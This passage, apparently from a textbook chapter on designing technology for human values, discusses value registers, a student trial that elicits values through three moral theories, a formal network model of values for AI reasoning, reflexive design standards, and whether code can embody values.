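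Engineers record the chain from core value to quality to requirement in a numbered register, so an auditor can trace a feature back to its purpose. Each requirement should have a minimum level. Without one, a long legal text with a button underneath can count as "informed consent". Where a failure could break the law or endanger someone's life or health, engineers also list the realistic threats to each requirement and build a control against each threat.

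To handle trade-offs, Spiekermann and Winkler turn to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist regardless of what anyone thinks of them and have a natural order. On this view, respect between doctors ranks above efficiency because it is good in itself. This gives designers a justification for their trade-offs, which value sensitive design leaves them to find on their own. But many philosophers deny that there is such an order, and it can mislead even those who accept it. For example, designers who rank respect above efficiency could overlook that an efficient database might save a cancer patient's life by getting her to a surgeon a month sooner.

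### One product, three moral theories

In this method, people identify the relevant values by answering three questions, each from a different moral theory. The utilitarian question is about the system's good and bad consequences, and the question from virtue ethics is about its effects on people's character. The question from deontology, the ethics of duty, is which of their own principles the system affects, counting only those they would want everyone to follow.

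*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports a trial of almost the same questions with 71 master's students in information systems. Working alone, 24 students considered a smart teddy bear and 12 considered an app for bicycle couriers. The other 35 worked in pairs on a telemedicine platform. Every student applied all three theories to one product, so the trial compares the same people's answers to different questions. Two coders found that 1,264 of the students' 1,471 ideas concerned values or virtues, and sorted those into 113 kinds.

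| | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Different values and virtues | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Largest category | Instrumental values (47%) | Virtues (66%) | Intrinsic values (57%) |

The questions drew attention to different things. When students thought about consequences, they mostly named familiar values such as health, privacy and profit. When they thought about character, some noticed that a polite bear might teach a child kindness, and that a companion who is always there might make the child less brave. When asked about duties, they raised equality and fairness for the telemedicine platform, and friendship and love for the bear. But values that concern the individual came up almost five times as often as social ones. The students raised only one environmental idea across all the products, a greener city with more bicycles, and they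 overlooked the waste that electronic bears would leave behind.

An earlier review had found 11 themes in 84 sets of AI guidelines. The students' lists covered all 11 for the courier app and 10 for each of the other products, and they also went well beyond those themes. This is decent evidence that a team should think about its own product instead of copying a published list.

It is weaker evidence for the moral theories. A question about character will produce virtues, so part of the result was certain in advance. The students also answered the question about duties last, when they had already used many of their ideas or could repeat them. A better trial would vary the order and give another group the same amount of time but no theory.

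### Values that a program can check

The requirements in a register can leave room for judgement because people will read them, but a program that reasons about values by itself needs conditions it can test. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) provide a formal model for this purpose in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. They build on the work of Schwartz and other social psychologists but do not adopt his ten values, because they think values may change and should come from the people concerned.

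Their model represents values as a network, V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows leading from general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives the importance of each node. The upper nodes are labels, such as "fairness", and some of the bottom nodes are properties that a computer can check. In a community whose members help each other, "fairness" might lead to "reciprocity" and then to the property that nobody asks for help more often than they offer it. In a community where volunteers support older people, nearly all of the older people would fail that check, so fairness might instead mean that the volunteers share the work evenly.

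Importance can run from −1, for a value that people oppose, to 1. A general value gets the average of the nodes directly below it. Suppose a community gives reciprocity 0.2 and an even workload 0.8. The importance of fairness is then

(0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5

Now suppose somebody adds a third interpretation, equal help for everyone regardless of need, which the community rates at −0.4. The importance of fairness falls to (0.2 + 0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.2. The community would seem to care less about fairness only because it had recorded an interpretation it rejects. Osman and d'Inverno leave the exact rule open, and a rule that took the highest rating instead of the average would avoid this result.

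They are now working with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on software that gives feedback on how well medical decisions fit four values: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. In one discussion, three doctors agreed that justice mattered most at their hospital and doing good least, an order that other hospitals might reverse. The software can reliably check a property once somebody has written it down, but it cannot check whether the property captures justice, which is a question of construct validity.

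Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, offer four standards for people who build models of this kind. They intend these as guides for reflection during the work, not as tests that a finished model passes or fails. For the rule that nobody may ask for help more often than they offer it, the standards suggest questions like these:

- **Value fidelity:** Is this what fairness means to the people in this community? A rule that suits one community may be wrong for the next.
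- **Appropriate accuracy:** Do the numbers stand for what they seem to? The rule counts an hour of babysitting and a week of nursing as one offer each.
- **Value legibility:** Does the model show the effects that matter? If a member is too embarrassed to ask for help, the figures will make the community look fairer.
- **Value contestation:** Who can challenge the rule? Someone who falls ill may need to do so quickly.

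Fish and Stark say a team should first ask whether to build a formal model at all. If it does build one, they recommend a simple model that people can understand over a complicated one meant to include everything.

### Can code contain a value?

People who design for values usually speak of "embedding" them in a system. Some philosophers of technology deny that this is possible, arguing that values belong to people and their social life and that code cannot contain them. They cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of a social network advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because the network auctioned each advertising space and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. A programmer who searched the code for a bias against women might have found nothing, because the result also depended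 on other companies' budgets and ideas about who shops.

The critics add that people see different values in the same machine. Many Israelis see Iron Dome, their country's anti-missile system, as protecting lives, while others see it as a means of domination. And if attackers find a way past it, does the code no longer embody the value of protection, even though nobody has changed it?

We can answer this last question with Van de Poel's distinction between the values a technology embodies and the values people realise by using it. A technology embodies a value if its designers aimed at that value and proper use tends to bring it about. A sea dike embodies safety, even if an exceptional storm floods the land behind it. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails even when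 used properly. A successful attack may therefore change what Iron Dome achieves without changing the values it embodies. Van de Poel counts the people who use an AI system and the rules they follow as part of the system, so he does not look for values in code alone.

Spiekermann and Winkler make a similar point when they write that systems "bear" values but do not "have" them. Engineers can build encryption into a system, but they cannot build in security itself, which people encounter only when they use the system. This deals with the objection about zeros and ones, since nobody has to believe that the code itself contains security.

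The job advertisement is a harder case for Van de Poel because his definition may seem too lenient on the system's owners. Nobody intended fewer women to see the advertisement, so by his definition the system does not embody a bias. He replies that once a harm keeps occurring, designers have a duty to design against it, and if they leave the system unchanged, it fails to embody fairness.

If they dropped the word "embed", the two sides would agree about most of what a team needs to know. Designers make some results more likely than others, but users and circumstances also affect the results. A team therefore has to keep monitoring a system after its release, especially one that keeps learning and may drift from what its designers intended. Van de Poel prefers "design for privacy" to "privacy by design" because design will never solve every privacy problem. He also acknowledges that nobody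 yet has a good method for checking whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. The chatbot team can test whether a message is deleted after 30 days, but somebody will have to visit the hospital to find out whether nurses copy messages into a spreadsheet before then.
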